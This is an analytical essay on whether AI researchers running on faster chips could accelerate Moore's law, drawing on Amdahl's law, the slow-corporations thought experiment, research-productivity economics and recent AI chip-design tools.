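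But Tyler's objection doesn't show that the old trend would continue once engineers ran on chips. Computers have taken over more and more of the calculation in chip design, while the engineers' own thinking has stayed at human speed. Better tools have reduced the time spent on that thinking only by removing the need for some of it. If the engineers ran on their own chips, every doubling would also shorten the time needed for the rest. Yudkowsky said he was asking how strong the feedback was, not whether Intel had any. If better computers changed Intel's pace only slightly, he added, something else must explain why progress was exponential. Perhaps customers cared about multiples of performance, and Intel spent whatever it took to reach the next multiple.

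We can combine the two ideas by letting engineers run on their own chips while everything else stays at today's speed. Suppose again that thinking takes 30% of the time at the start and that the first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers are then twice as fast, and under Amdahl's law the next three doublings take 15.3, 14 and 13.3 months. The doubling time never falls below 12.6 months, however fast the engineers become. Hardware speed therefore approaches a new Moore's law about 1.4 times as fast as the old one, the kind of outcome Kitchen predicted, whereas in Yudkowsky's model it reaches infinity after 36 months.

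With an elasticity of 1, the doublings take 18, 14.6, 11.9 months and so on, each about 19% shorter than the one before. They add up to 96 months, so this version does reach infinity, after eight years instead of three. The elasticity determines whether that happens, while the share of time spent on thinking affects how long it takes.

### Slow corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) applies the slowed-down thought experiment to research on AI algorithms. Ryan Greenblatt, the main author, wanted to know how much this research would speed up if AIs did all of it. He was arguing against people who expect the supply of computing power (compute) to limit the gain. The essay compares three imaginary companies and measures their compute in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

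| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

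NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after 200,000 AIs, each thinking 50 times faster than a person, have taken over the research. The AIs experience 50 subjective years in each calendar year, so the company's 10 million chips seem to them to work 50 times slower. The table therefore lists only 200,000 chips for AutomatedCorp.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so he infers a speedup of at least about ten, and his best guess is 20. Someone who thinks AutomatedCorp would gain little should explain why SlowCorp would lose so much, or claim that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp.

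Greenblatt tries to make the two steps comparable. Adding staff brings diminishing returns, because more people duplicate each other's work and need more managing, so he gives SlowCorp a fifth of NormalCorp's staff and AutomatedCorp 50 times as many people as NormalCorp. He expects these two changes to matter about equally. He admits that a week is an especially awkward length for people, who need time to settle into a task, and suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks if this affects the reader's guess.

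Amdahl's law provides the explanation he asks for. Suppose we ignore the number and quality of the staff, and thinking 50 times slower makes research take ten times as long. Thinking must then account for about 18% of the time at NormalCorp, so thinking 50 times faster would speed up research only 1.22-fold.

Greenblatt answers this sort of reply by imagining aliens who think 50 times slower than we do but have as much compute. Their researchers could describe the same three companies, but for them the step up to AutomatedCorp would be much like our step up from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. If they concluded that faster thinking would hardly help, they would be wrong. Unless we have reason to believe that the returns to faster thinking fall off just above human speed, we should expect the two steps to be similar.

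The story is persuasive if we know nothing about how researchers spend their time, but either species could find this out by keeping records. In the Amdahl example, the aliens would spend about 92% of each project thinking, and we would spend 18%. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that a detailed account of how research works, or an experiment that varied the labour, could break the symmetry. They doubt that anyone could reliably produce such an account for AI.

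### Compute as the limit

All three companies have the same total compute, so AutomatedCorp can't get ahead by using more. The authors also tell readers to ignore any advantage from running one computation for many subjective years. They assume that the AIs use about a fifth of the company's chips, and that earlier progress in algorithms has greatly reduced the compute experiments need. For example, AutomatedCorp might train a model roughly as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, in a week on 100 H100s.

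They then consider an objection from economics. A company will hire researchers and buy chips until another dollar spent on either brings the same benefit. If the amount of one input then changes a great deal, the loss from having much less of it can be far larger than the gain from having much more. A farmer with a fixed amount of land would grow far less wheat with a hundredth of the water, but hardly any more with a hundred times as much.

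Greenblatt doubts that this matters much. Between 2012 and 2025, the compute used in machine-learning research grew more than ten-million-fold, far more than the number of researchers, yet both remained useful. If compute and researchers could replace each other only within a narrow range, the field should have left that range long ago. He adds that companies can't buy faster brains, so there is no reason to think they already have as much thinking speed as they could use.

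In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a critic answered that the scarce input had always been the number of experiments close in size to the largest models of the day, rather than compute as such. That number hadn't grown, because the models had grown along with the compute. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models and run many more experiments near that size. The critic agreed that this might work but doubted that researchers could learn enough from small experiments. He asked whether anyone could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2, which was state of the art in 2019.

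The data so far don't settle who is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the wages, staff and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies used more of it per employee, and the size of this shift indicates how readily one can replace the other. With compute as the input, the estimate was 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for the growing size of the largest models, they got −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

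Both estimates rest on just 27 yearly observations and a lot of guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed every company used a third as much for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This effectively holds the number of large experiments constant, which they admit could badly distort the second estimate. Forethought argues that this number has fallen over the past ten years, and that progress in algorithms should have slowed if large experiments were the bottleneck. Researchers still haven't agreed, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed.

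### Companies built around their present mix

The most serious objection in the comments is that AI companies have built their methods around their present ratio of researchers to chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for every researcher, and nobody today would know what to do with them. A normal training run for a large model takes longer than a week, so SlowCorp couldn't finish one. When compute grew ten-million-fold, the growth took more than a decade, so AI companies had time to adapt.

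The commenter argues that SlowCorp therefore suffers both from having less thinking to work with and from having to use methods designed for a different kind of company. AutomatedCorp has more thinking to work with, but it also has to use methods designed for a different kind of company, so the abrupt change in the mix disrupts it too. A fairer comparison would be with a slow company in a world where researchers had always been that slow. Such a company would have trained its models in a day and automated far more of its experiments. He thinks it would still be slower than today's companies, but he couldn't say by how much.

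The commenter himself largely accepts that AutomatedCorp would soon adapt, because 50 subjective years is plenty of time to work out new methods. Forethought similarly expects fast AIs to reorganise research in days or weeks. This answers the worry that AutomatedCorp would be stuck with unsuitable methods, but it doesn't fix the problem with Greenblatt's estimate of a tenfold or greater speedup, which he based on a guess about how badly SlowCorp would do. If part of SlowCorp's trouble is disruption, that part isn't evidence about the gain from faster thinking.

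### From AI companies to chip companies

Greenblatt's demand for consistency applies to chips as well. Anyone who agrees that slower engineers would delay the next generation of chips has accepted that the pace depends partly on thinking, and can't also say that it depends only on calendar time. But the harm from slowing researchers down gives us much less reason to expect a matching gain from speeding them up in chips than in AI research.

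For chips, we have some of the records we would need to judge whether we are like the slow aliens. The published times for wafers and construction suggest that TSMC could start production 1.3 to 3 times as fast if thinking took no time, which would mean that thinking takes up between 23% and 67% of the time now. Under Amdahl's law, thinking ten times faster would then speed up development by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5, while thinking ten times slower would make it take 3 to 7 times as long. The range is wide and probably overstates thinking's share, but even at the top of it the slowdown factor is nearly three times the speedup factor.

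Holding total compute constant doesn't work for chips either. An AI company can, at least roughly, replace 10 million processors running for a year with 500 million running for a week. But fifty times as many fabs wouldn't finish any advanced wafers in a week, because a wafer normally takes about four months to make. A slow chip company therefore can't make up for lost time with more equipment the way SlowCorp does on paper.

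Experiments are also getting easier to run in AI but slower in chipmaking. Better algorithms let an AI company train a model of a given ability with less compute, so its researchers can test more ideas on the same chips. Full test wafers, by contrast, tend to take longer with each new chip process. Engineers can run wafers through only part of the process, which is the closest they have to a small-scale experiment, but these partial runs can't show whether the whole recipe works.

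Chipmakers would also find it harder to adapt than AI companies, which can change their methods mostly by writing software. A chipmaker that wanted shorter queues or single-wafer machines would have to order equipment and perhaps rebuild its fabs. It could reorganise itself around faster engineers over ten or twenty years, which would probably raise the elasticity, but not in a few weeks.

How much this matters depends on whether physical work can speed up at all. A survey in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) asked respondents to judge two figures drawn from optimistic scenarios in the literature, in which very advanced AI makes mental tasks about 100 times faster and physical ones about 25 times faster. If chip development were 30% thinking and both figures applied to it, it would become 32 times as fast. If only the thinking sped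 up 100-fold, it would become 1.42 times as fast. Nobody has shown that a fab could run 25 times faster, but even a modest increase in the speed of physical work would then speed up chip development more than another tenfold increase in the speed of thought.

Greenblatt's reasoning fits chip design better than any other part of the industry. Designers work mostly in software, they can run more simulations by buying more computers, and they don't need a finished wafer until late in the project. Faster engineers would probably produce better designs for existing manufacturing processes well before they could make new processes arrive much sooner. Price-performance would then improve earlier than transistor counts, as it did when Nvidia added hardware specialised for AI arithmetic.

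## What does the growth of research effort show?

Moore's law kept roughly the same pace for decades while chip companies spent more and more on research. If each doubling had taken the same amount of research as the one before, the extra effort should have made the doublings come faster. They didn't, which suggests that chips became harder to improve. Faster researchers would reach the harder problems sooner, so how much they sped up Moore's law would depend on how quickly the difficulty rises.

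### Eighteen times the research

The best-known estimate comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They added up the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 chip equipment makers, and divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers.

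As the blog Nintil explains, Bloom and colleagues assume that progress continued as usual and calculate how much research effort it took, rather than testing whether progress slowed. For chips, they assume that the number of transistors doubled every two years, a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues kept this figure in the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020.

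The size of the rise depends on which spending counts. Many of the companies also did research unrelated to chips, so the economists used patents to estimate the relevant share. About 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors in 1970, but only 8% in 2010. Scaling down every company's spending in this way gives only an eightfold rise in effort. A measure that counts all the research of specialised chip companies, but only part of what conglomerates and some newer firms spent, gives a 26-fold rise. Intel's own effort rose 347-fold, but the company had only 0.4% of the industry's estimated research spending in 1971.

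Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the word "harder" because the word depends on measuring progress in percentages. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over the period, so the number each researcher added per year rose about 165,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage, and they admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. Percentages are still the right measure here because Moore's law is about doublings.

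### The growth equation

To explain the pattern, Bloom and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of growth. Let A be the number of transistors on a chip and S the research effort. Then

(dA/dt)/A = α A^(−β) S,

where α is a constant and β measures how quickly research gets harder as chips improve. The left side is the growth rate. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep up exponential growth forever. If β is positive, each researcher adds less to the growth rate as A rises.

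For the growth rate to stay constant, S has to grow just fast enough to make up for the fall in A^(−β). This means that

growth of S = β × growth of A.

With effort growing at 6.8% and transistor counts at 35%, β is about 0.2. Its inverse, 1/β, is about 5. This is the returns to research effort, the number of times hardware doubles with each doubling of effort. Counting doublings also gives about 5, since transistor counts doubled 21.5 times from 1971 to 2014 and effort doubled about 4.2 times. The eightfold rise in effort would imply returns of about 7, the 26-fold rise about 4.6, and even the figure for Intel alone gives 2.6.

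These returns are unusually high. For the American economy as a whole, β is more than 3, so each doubling of research raises productivity by only about a third of a doubling. Bloom and colleagues find a lower β than the one for chips in only one of their two measures for cotton, and in no other case. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because research effort grew so fast, and they attribute that growth to the huge demand for better computers.

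The equation also lets us estimate what would have happened without the extra researchers. If S is constant, integrating gives

A^β = A₀^β + αβSt,

where A₀ is the starting level. With β = 0.2, A eventually grows as the fifth power of time. A workforce that stayed at its 1971 size would have increased transistor counts about a thousandfold by 2014, instead of three-million-fold, and the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to eight.

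Yudkowsky assumed that hardware improves exponentially with total research, but the record supports that only if research effort stayed constant. On Bloom's figures, hardware improves with roughly the fifth power of total research. That curve is much flatter than an exponential, but Yudkowsky's model still reaches infinity with it, as it would with any curve clearly steeper than a straight line.

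We can also apply the equation to a single speedup. Suppose that all research effort, including experiments and equipment, suddenly became ten times as effective and then went on growing at about 7% a year. Hardware would improve ten times as fast at first, then slow down because researchers would use up the easier improvements sooner. The pace would be about 6.2 times normal after one year, 2.8 after five and 1.8 after ten, and would eventually return to normal. The industry would still keep the lead it had gained, having achieved nearly 12 doublings in the first five years instead of 2.5.

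### When chips supply the research

A lasting acceleration requires research effort to keep growing faster, as it might if the researchers ran on the chips they improve. Suppose research effort S is proportional to A^φ, so that each doubling of hardware supplies φ doublings of effort. Substituting A^φ for S in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(φ − β). Growth then accelerates if φ is greater than β and slows if φ is smaller.

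If every doubling of hardware also doubles research effort, φ is 1, and growth accelerates whenever β is below 1, or equivalently, whenever returns to research effort are above 1. The table uses a β of 0.2 and assumes that growth starts at 35% a year, that researchers upgrade after each doubling, and that nobody adds any other effort. The first doubling then takes just under 26 months, slightly longer than usual because effort doesn't rise until the doubling is complete.

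| Doublings of effort per doubling of hardware (φ) | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | What happens to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | Reaches infinity after about 5 years |
| 0.5 | 81% | Reaches infinity after about 11 years |
| 0.3 | 93% | Reaches infinity after about 32 years |
| 0.2 | 100% | Keeps doubling every 26 months |
| 0 | 115% | Slows down steadily |

When φ is 1, the rising difficulty makes little difference. If chips didn't get harder to improve, the same stepped calculation with a two-year doubling time would reach infinity after four years instead of five.

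The argument is about φ, which equals 1 only if better chips supply more of everything that research needs, including test wafers and machine time. If they supply only thinking, φ depends on how well thinking can replace the rest. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, φ is the share of research that consists of thinking. A share of 30% would give 32 years, compared with eight in the previous section, which used a shorter doubling time and ignored rising difficulty. If the elasticity is below 1, φ falls towards zero as thinking becomes plentiful, and acceleration stops however high the returns are. With returns of 5, chips have to supply only a little over a fifth of a doubling in effort each time, but we can't tell from the returns whether they would.

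### Would a steep difficulty curve have slowed the past?

Yudkowsky claimed in 2013 that any smooth difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers never achieved exponential progress. As stated, this is false if research effort grows exponentially, because the growth equation then allows exponential progress even when β is 1 or more, though no faster than effort grows.

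We can use the measured effort to test a weaker version of his claim. When φ is 1, a difficulty curve needs a β of at least 1 to prevent acceleration. If β is 1, growth starts at its actual 1971 rate and effort rises 18-fold, transistor counts would grow about 90-fold by 2014 and would then be growing only 7% a year. They actually grew about three-million-fold. To match that with a β of 1, the industry would have had to expand its research by 35% a year instead of 6.8%.

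So Yudkowsky's inference holds for this family of curves, but it depends on the spending data as well as the smooth record of Moore's law. William Kitchen was right in 1996 that the number of designers had been growing. That growth explains much of the progress, but not enough to bring the returns below 1.

However, dividing all spending by wages may greatly understate the growth of effort, because a dollar spent on computing bought far more in 2014 than in 1971. If computing does a tenth of the work in research and its price fell by 35% a year relative to wages, effective effort grew by about 10% a year, and the estimated returns fall from 5 to 3.4. Computing would have to do about 80% of the work to bring them down to 1. Yudkowsky's guess in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that computers from the future would barely help Intel implies a share of about 1%, though Jed, the former Intel engineer,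 would have put it much higher for chip design.

Chipmakers also benefit from discoveries in other fields. Bloom and colleagues point out that an idea borrowed from materials science would raise the measured productivity of chip research, so such ideas can't explain why that productivity fell. But borrowed ideas do make the returns to chip research look too high. If some of the 21.5 doublings came from research that the economists didn't count, chip companies that doubled only their own effort would get fewer than five doublings.

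### Thorstad's case for scepticism

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses the 18-fold fall in research productivity as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy fish are caught first and later catches take longer. Drug research followed this pattern. Each billion inflation-adjusted dollars yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad says that Moore's law continued only because of "astronomical increases" in labour and capital, which he calls unsustainable. Falling research productivity is one of his five reasons for doubting an explosion. He doesn't claim that it makes one impossible, but he thinks it leaves people who predict one with a lot to prove.

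He is right that people can't keep increasing research effort by 7% a year indefinitely, since the number of potential researchers doesn't grow that fast. If effort stopped growing, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the one before, and after ten doublings, the next would take four times as long as the first.

But Carl Shulman and Tom Davidson draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. If AIs do the research, the supply of researchers grows with the supply of computing power, and five doublings of hardware for each doubling of research effort is more than enough for acceleration. That figure of five already accounts for the fall in productivity that Thorstad cites. To show that the feedback would die out, he would have to show that productivity falls faster than better chips can make up for. Moore's law is a poor example for his argument because its diminishing returns are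 so mild.

Thorstad also questions the step from better chips to better researchers. According to a summary of his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that hardware improvements over the past fifty years have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. If this continues, doubling the hardware less than doubles useful research, and φ is below 1. This is a serious objection to a theory in which each chip produces a smarter designer, but it matters less for a speed explosion, which doesn't need smarter designers.

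Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the same test to AI software. It concludes that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, so automating the research with AI could set off an accelerating loop. The returns for software aren't evidence about chips, but the main obstacles are similar. Forethought names the fixed supply of computing power for experiments and the time needed to train each new system, and faster thinking doesn't automatically improve either.

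### More researchers or faster ones?

So far we have treated ten researchers working for one year as equal to one researcher working for ten years. But larger teams often duplicate work, and some of the extra people may have to wait for others to finish. Economists allow for this by replacing S in the growth equation with S^λ, where λ is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers get only twice as much done.

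The growth of transistor counts is then λ/β times the growth of effort. We observe only these two growth rates, so we can calculate that λ/β is about 5, but not λ or β separately. Chips may have become harder to improve, or the extra researchers may have made each other less productive. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main estimates. They argue that spending already gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less, and that duplication may matter less when teams grow gradually. They also note that economists don't agree on a value for λ. When they set it to 0.75, research productivity falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%.

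The difference matters a lot for faster researchers, because someone who thinks twice as fast does twice as much without anyone else duplicating the work. The table compares ten times as many researchers with researchers who work ten times as fast, again assuming that their equipment keeps up. All four rows fit the historical record equally well.

| λ | β | Ten times as many researchers: speedup at first | Ten times as fast: speedup at first | Ten times as fast: speedup after five years |
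|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 10 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 5.6 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 3.2 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.6 | 10 | 6.2 |

If adding people speeds up research less, then more of the past rise in effort was wasted and less of it went into overcoming harder problems, so the advantage of faster researchers lasts longer.

Yudkowsky thinks science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. In his judgement, science and technology changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in scientists, though he admits he knows most of these fields only from a distance. One explanation, which Bloom and colleagues later tested, is that problems get harder and fields add just enough scientists to compensate. Yudkowsky finds this plausible for Intel, which plans its research centrally, but doubts that whole sciences could coordinate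 so neatly. He also considers that discoveries may have to come in sequence, but suspects that most of the trouble lies in how people organise research. For example, he says a ten-person start-up often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand.

Yudkowsky's evidence that discoveries at Intel come in sequence is that the company didn't double its research staff to bring out chips twice as fast. Over a longer period, though, Intel did double its research, more than eight times between 1971 and 2014 on Bloom's measure, and its chips didn't start to arrive hundreds of times faster. This fits Yudkowsky's explanation, but it fits rising difficulty just as well. Even if extra researchers were fully productive, doubling the staff once would double the pace only at first. Intel would have had to pay twice as much for research, and each new factory would have had less time to earn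 back its cost. The company could therefore have had good reasons not to double its staff, whether or not discoveries come in sequence.

Shulman's alternative explanation was that Intel may have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. This is plausible, because the economists behind the Bloom data had to count dozens of companies, including equipment makers, to measure the effort behind Moore's law. His explanation also involves a sequence of steps, but they are spread across many organisations. A single company with fast engineers would still have to wait for suppliers working at ordinary speed, but if researchers everywhere thought faster, the outside discoveries would arrive sooner too, unless they depended on slow experiments.

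### What the money paid for

Research spending doesn't show how much of the work is thinking. An "effective researcher" in the Bloom data is an amount of money, and companies spend part of it on machines, materials and test wafers. The economists knew this, but they were testing whether a constant number of researchers could produce constant exponential growth. For that purpose, it makes sense to convert all research spending into the number of people it could hire.

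This measure of total effort doesn't work for a thought experiment in which only the researchers speed up, because it combines their salaries with all other research spending. Suppose that salaries made up 60% of spending in 1971 and 40% in 2014. The 18-fold rise in total effort would then consist of 12 times as many researchers and 27 times as much spending on everything else, relative to wages. If the salary share had instead risen from 40% to 60%, the number of researchers would have grown 27-fold and everything else 12-fold. The total is the same in both cases, but the first suggests that experiments had become the more expensive part of progress.

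The research budget also leaves out most of the cost of building factories and much of what engineers learn while running them. If improvement depends partly on cumulative production, as in Wright's law, the effort behind Moore's law includes all the work of making wafers for sale.

To measure how much time thinking takes, we would need project schedules that record when engineers were working on a problem and when they were waiting for a result. A breakdown of research budgets into salaries and equipment would help, but it wouldn't measure time. A test wafer may cost little compared with the salaries of the engineers waiting for it, yet delay the next decision by four months.

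### Running out of room

In the growth equation, research gets harder at the same rate forever, so enough effort always produces another doubling. Real chips have physical limits, and the average returns from 1971 to 2014 may greatly overstate what researchers will get near those limits.

Past returns to research effort may not continue, as happened with clock frequency. It rose for decades and then stalled around 2004, although research effort was still growing ten years later. An estimate of returns based on the earlier record would have predicted further doublings, but measured by clock frequency, returns since the stall have been close to zero. The stall also affects φ, because an AI whose work can't be split into more parallel pieces gains little speed from a chip with more transistors.

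The returns for transistor counts may already be falling. If counts now double every three years, as Pat Gelsinger suggested in 2023, they grow about 23% a year. If effort has continued to grow at its old rate, the returns are about 3.4 instead of 5, which is still well above 1. But Bloom's data end in 2014, so we don't know how fast effort has grown since.

Suppose the industry could shrink the planned 42-nanometre spacing between transistors to about 5 nanometres in both directions, but no further. Neighbouring transistors would then be about 20 silicon atoms apart, and density would have doubled six times. This would take 12 years at the traditional pace. If the chips supplied all the research effort, it would take just under five years, which is about 2.5 times faster. With a limit this close, it matters much less whether growth is exponential or accelerating.

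Thorstad gives an example of accelerating growth that stopped. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the world's population would become infinite in 2026. The population grew rapidly for a while, but in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The earlier data fitted an accelerating curve but didn't show what would eventually slow the growth.

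The limits of computing in general may be much further away than those of flat silicon chips. Yudkowsky calculates that, at room temperature and with the 20 watts a human brain uses, thermodynamics would allow about 7 × 10^21 basic operations a second if each operation erases one bit of information. Engineers might get closer to this limit by stacking transistors or inventing different devices. But the returns of 5 come from improving one kind of device over 43 years, and a different kind might need far more research or far more experiments before it worked at all.

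## Has AI made chips improve faster so far?

AI tools now do some of the mental work that goes into new chips, so they are the closest we have to a real test of the thought experiment. Companies that build or use these tools say the tools have cut some design tasks from months to days. But new generations of chips don't arrive any sooner than before.

The use of AI in chip design so far is a weak test of whether faster researchers would speed up Moore's law, because the engineers still think at their usual speed and the tools take over only part of their work. Most of the evidence also comes from companies describing their own products, and the most ambitious designs exist only in simulation or on reprogrammable test chips.

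### Google's chip layouts

Before a fab can make a chip, designers have to decide where to put its large blocks, such as memories and processor cores. Bad positions make the wires longer, which wastes power and delays signals. In 2021 a team at Google reported in *Nature* that a program could arrange the blocks in under six hours, at least as well as people did. The program, later named AlphaChip, places the blocks one at a time, then receives a score based on the estimated length of the wires and how crowded the chip is. It learns from many attempts.

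Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) re-tested AlphaChip in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* and questioned whether it beat older methods. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) defended Google's program in *That Chip Has Sailed*, arguing that the test was unfair because the critics had skipped pre-training, in which the program practises on other chips. On one open-source processor, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without pre-training to get close to the result it reached in six hours with it. They also objected that the critics had used less computing power, stopped the training too early and chosen chips from older manufacturing processes.

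Cheng and colleagues have since revised their paper to answer these objections. They used a version of AlphaChip that Google had pre-trained, doubled the recommended amount of training and added 7-nanometre designs. They compared it with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Annealing produced shorter wires in seven of nine test cases and a better overall score in six, while AlphaChip did better on one measure of signal timing in six. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. For one processor, AlphaChip used about 24 times as much computing as annealing, while a commercial program used far less than either and produced wires 30% shorter than AlphaChip's.

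Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Kahng is the senior author of a rival layout method and Goldie and her colleagues were defending their own work. *Nature* reviewed the original paper again and upheld it in 2024, but the critics say Google still hadn't released all of its data and code by November 2025. Goldie and colleagues also report a blind comparison from 2020 in which AlphaChip easily beat two commercial programs, but the software licences don't allow them to publish it. The re-test is better evidence of how AlphaChip compares with other methods, because other people can repeat it.

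Google does use AlphaChip's layouts in real products, though. Google says it used 10 of them in the AI processor (TPU) design it sent for manufacturing in August 2020, 15 in another in September 2021 and 25 in a third in October 2022. Both gaps were 13 months, so the designs didn't follow each other any faster even though AlphaChip did more of the work on each one. Three dates can't rule out that AlphaChip saved a little time, and Google may have wanted better layouts more than earlier ones.

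The re-test doesn't suggest a large time saving either. Human experts took less than 12 hours on each test design, while AlphaChip took 36 to 113 hours on the critics' computers, which the critics estimated to be 2.6 times slower than Google's. People may take much longer on Google's own blocks than on these test designs.

### AlphaEvolve's circuit

AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a piece of code and keep the versions that score best. In 2025 Google gave it the description of an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, and Google's chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. However, the software that later turns such descriptions into logic gates made the same saving independently. The finished chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve, and there's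 no sign that it was ready any earlier.

Google Cloud, which sells access to AlphaEvolve, tells customers that AlphaEvolve "accelerated the design" of the next TPUs by finding more efficient circuits. A more efficient circuit improves the chip but doesn't necessarily make it arrive sooner.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) makes the stronger claim that engineers now regularly use the system to optimise the next generation of TPUs. It also reports that the system took two days to improve the rules for which data a processor's small, fast memory should discard, a job that had previously taken people months. If that's accurate, it's a very large time saving on one task, but Google gives no estimate of how much sooner a whole chip will be ready.

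### Agents that design whole processors

Engineers describe a new processor in code, test that the code works, and then use software to turn it into a physical layout. For years, AI helped with individual steps. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* says that the two leading suppliers of design software, Cadence and Synopsys, announced hundreds of designs completed with their AI tools in 2023 and 2024. But engineers still set the goals, ran each tool and decided what to try next.

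An early attempt to automate more of the work shows that a speedup can be misleading. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes a program that produced a working processor from examples of inputs and outputs in under five hours, compared with about 5,000 hours of work for a human version. But the processor performed only about as well as the Intel 80486SX, released in 1991.

Language models then made it possible to automate the process from a written request. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025), AI agents designed two simple processors with engineers' help, especially in debugging. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that an agent built by their company, Verkor, turned a 219-word request into the complete layout of a small processor, VerCore, in 12 hours without such help.

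The agent wrote the code and compared the processor's behaviour with a standard simulator's. When the two disagreed, it looked for the cause. In one case, the processor was executing instructions it should have skipped after a jump to another part of the program. The agent traced the mistake to faulty control logic and worked out a fix. The finished design reached 1.48 billion cycles a second, short of its target of 1.6 billion, and Verkor compares its performance to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011. The layout follows the rules of a 7-nanometre process that universities use for research, so it isn't ready to be manufactured.

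Verkor did that work in December 2025. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that by May 2026 a new version of the system could handle tasks 80 times larger. In 80 hours, the new version designed VerTQ, a circuit for a method Google had announced six weeks earlier for saving memory in language models. Critics had raised the possibility that the agent produced VerCore by memorising an existing design. That is harder to argue for VerTQ, because Verkor knew of no other hardware for the method.

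In August 2026, the start-up Architect Labs went further and announced Redwood, which it called the first AI chip designed entirely by AI. Two people wrote the specification, and the company says its system did the rest in under two weeks. Redwood runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after it is made. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian technology press, reports that a new version was running less than 48 hours after a change to the specification.

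The company said in its announcement that Redwood outperforms Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots and similar devices, but in the measurements Redwood produced 12.1 tokens (pieces of text) a second and the Jetson produced 28. The company projects 49 for a manufactured version, which is about what the FPGA version would produce if it ran at the Jetson's clock speed and its output rose in proportion. That projection may be reasonable, but nobody can check it until the chip exists.

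Architect Labs also tried a small version of Yudkowsky's loop. It ran a language model on Redwood, and the model found several improvements to the operations that Redwood was performing for it. The Russian article points out that this is far narrower than what people usually mean by self-improving AI. It was also possible only because Redwood ran on an FPGA, which can be reconfigured without manufacturing a new chip. With a manufactured chip, the improved version would have taken months to make.

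In November 2026, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reported a start-up's claim that AI agents had designed a general-purpose processor, Frostbite, from scratch. The start-up claims 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simpler type of processor, or 3.83 times on the 15 test programs without AI tuning. These figures also come from tests before manufacturing.

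| Design | Claimed time | Who checked it | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip layouts | Under 6 hours each | Google's chip designers; outside researchers dispute the advantage | Manufactured chips |
| VerCore, a small processor | 12 hours | The agent, using a simulator | Layout for a research process |
| VerTQ, an AI circuit | 80 hours | The agent, using a software version | Layout for an FPGA |
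| Redwood, an AI chip | Under 2 weeks | The company's own system | Running on an FPGA |

Independent researchers are more cautious. *LACE* (2026), an August paper on adding new instructions to existing processors, reviews earlier language-model systems and finds none that can generate a whole processor with a high success rate. *QiMeng* (2025), which describes a project to fully automate processor design, says that language models work by producing likely answers, which conflicts with the strict correctness that processors require.

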